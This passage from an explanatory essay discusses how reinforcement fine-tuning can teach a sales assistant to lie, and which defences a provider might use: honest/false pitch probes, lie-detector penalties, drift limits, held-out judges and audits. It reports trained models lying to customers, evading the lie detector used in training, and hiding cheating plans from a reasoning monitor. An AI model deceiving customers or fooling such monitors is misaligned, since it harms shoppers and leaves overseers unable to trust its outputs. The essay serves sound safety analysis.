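But the provider's pitches might win because they are better written. To isolate the effect of the lie, each false pitch needs an honest twin about the same product, with the same length and tone. Huang and colleagues prove a bound that gives a rough idea of how many pairs this takes. With $n$ false pitches, $n$ honest ones, rewards between 0 and $C$ and a true average difference of $\Delta$, the chance that the honest pitches come out ahead anyway is at most

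$$2\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\Delta^2}{2C^2}\right)$$

For the shop, $\Delta$ is 0.4 and $C$ is 1, so 47 pairs keep this chance below 5%. The bound doesn't cover false alarms. If a grader bought equally often from honest and dishonest pitches, the difference would be zero or more over half the time, and Bait's rule would flag the grader each time. The provider could use 100 pairs and raise an alarm only when the difference exceeds 0.2. Both kinds of error would then be below 1% if the pitches sell at the rates assumed here.

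The arithmetic is easy, but the provider has to know that the claims are false, and it doesn't have the shop's price calendar. It could invent a tent and write its specifications, as long as the simulated customer can handle a product that isn't in the catalogue. Since the reward comes at the end of a conversation, the provider also needs a model that can keep up the lie when the customer asks questions. If the shop rewards real purchases, the provider can't run this probe without lying to real shoppers.

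A probe also tests only the tactics the provider has thought of. Probably nobody would have tested Williams and colleagues' booking grader with remarks about the weather in New York. Providers could add tactics they find in other customers' jobs, which would help with common tactics but not with new ones.

Almost any sales reward that ignores honesty might fail the probe, including one from a well-meaning shop, so failure isn't evidence of bad intent. Bait's response of reversing the rewards would be wrong here because nearly all the assistant's early pitches are honest, and it would learn to avoid making honest sales. The provider would do better to show the shop the result and require a penalty for false claims in the reward before training starts.

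### Adding a penalty for lies

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) of FAR.AI tested such a penalty in a setting where undetected lies earn high reward. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and an answer that the background contradicts. In one example, a company's finance chief asks whether anything has gone wrong with an app that, according to the background, recommended unsuitable content to children.

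Researchers used 5% of their examples to train a lie detector that reads a language model's internal activity. They assigned a value of 1 to truthful answers, −1 to lies the detector caught and 2 to lies it missed. They then trained a reward model on preferences based on these values and used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO.

On these values, lying should stop paying fairly soon. If the detector catches a fraction $q$ of all lies, whatever their wording, the average lie is worth

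$$2(1-q) - q = 2 - 3q$$

which is less than 1 once $q$ exceeds a third. But when the detector caught less than about 70% of the lies in the dataset, the trained models lied in over 85% of their answers. With a detector that caught 95%, one trained model lied in only 8% of its answers.

The gap between a third and 70% probably arose because training led the models to lies that the detector was bad at catching. Cundy and Gleave report that the trained models' answers nearly always got past the detector used in training. A provider therefore can't set its penalty from a catch rate measured before training.

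The same experiment supports the idea that the problem gets worse when a model searches through its own answers. Models trained with direct preference optimization, which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, lied less than 25% of the time with realistic detectors. Cundy and Gleave suggest that a model can't easily learn to fool a detector from one pair of answers per question, whereas with GRPO it learns which of several attempts succeeded.

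All the lies in this dataset contradicted something in the prompt. A false claim like "This price ends tonight" usually doesn't contradict the prompt, so a detector trained on this dataset might miss it. The shop could fix this by putting each offer's real end date in the prompt. An additional grader could then check the claim, and the assistant would have a true answer to give. This seems more promising than mixing general safety examples into training, which did little to make Williams and colleagues' chatbots safer. Checking claims might still reduce sales, as Abdulhai and colleagues found when they rewarded a house seller for low deception.

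### Limiting how far the model can move

A provider could also set a minimum for β, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Cundy and Gleave tested different values of β with two lie detectors. With the weaker detector, which caught about 70% of lies, about 90% of the answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, but the share of deceptive answers fell towards zero as β rose. With the better detector, which caught about 90%, β made much less difference.

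The lowest setting tested, 0.001, put almost no limit on how the model could change, and every answer followed the same template. Each opened by announcing caution, then cited "initial reports" for a vague claim. The default of 0.1 produced much more varied and fluent answers.

In the shop example, raising β from 0.05 to 0.2 would reduce the share of answers with an invented deadline from 97% to 7%. But it would also hold back honest improvements. If the cheap-tarpaulin pitch were the only one that beat the ordinary pitch, the same change would reduce its share from 99% to 9%. Customers buy RFT to change the model, so a provider that sets a high minimum β limits the change they are paying for.

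The limit only keeps a model close to its reference model, so it would do little for a company whose starting model already lies to customers in 30% of difficult cases. It would also do little if the provider let a customer run several training jobs in a row without measuring the total distance from the original model. Cundy and Gleave doubt that strong limits are practical for the most advanced models, because developers of reasoning models now train with lower and lower values of β.

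### Keeping one test out of training

Training can adapt to any check that affects the reward. Cundy and Gleave point to an experiment by Baker and colleagues, who used a monitor to read a model's written reasoning and penalized the model when the reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The reasoning changed so that it no longer set off the monitor. Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend an additional check that plays no part in training.

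A provider could have a judge model review a sample of rollouts from the end of training and use the result only to decide whether to release the assistant. The provider would need to give the judge the facts about the shop's products, and the judge could still miss subtle manipulation, as the one that filtered Williams and colleagues' conversations did. The check would also be less useful if the shop could keep adjusting its reward and retraining until a model passed.

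The provider can audit the finished assistant in a similar way, by having a tester play a hesitant shopper. The tester should ask the original model the same questions, because it also invents deadlines occasionally. If 36% of the trained assistant's replies invent a deadline, 20 test conversations will almost certainly include an example. If only 7% do, the chance of seeing one is about 77%. An assistant that manipulates only certain users is much harder to catch, and the tester would have to vary the personal details in the prompt as well as the questions. The customer's training prompts show which details the assistant will see.

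An auditor can also compare the lie detector's scores for a model's answers with its scores for truthful answers. One of Cundy and Gleave's models lied in 93% of its answers to 100 test questions, and almost all the answers scored below the threshold used in training. An auditor who only counted alarms would have passed the model. But many of those answers scored much higher than truthful ones, so comparing the two sets of scores would have shown that something was wrong. Lowering the threshold would catch more lies but would also cause more false alarms.

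### Approving graders and customers

A reviewer who reads the shop's grader can see that a sale made by lying would earn the full reward, and can ask for a change without suspecting the shop of anything. This requires a readable scoring rule. If the score comes from an outside endpoint, the provider has to rely on probes or require graders to run on its own systems. OpenAI did the latter, which also ruled out rewards based on live purchases.

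Restricting who may use the service helps mainly against the fraudster. If customers need Microsoft's approval to train GPT-5, Microsoft can turn away a company with a record of fraud, and it knows whom to hold responsible later. The well-meaning camping shop would pass any reasonable check and could still end up with an assistant that invents deadlines.

Neither kind of approval applies to a customer who downloads an open-weight model and trains it on rented hardware. Nor do probes, compulsory penalties, drift limits or audits, because a provider has to carry them out. Token Buncher's protection is part of the weights, so it would remain after the download, but it covers harmful requests, not questions about tents.
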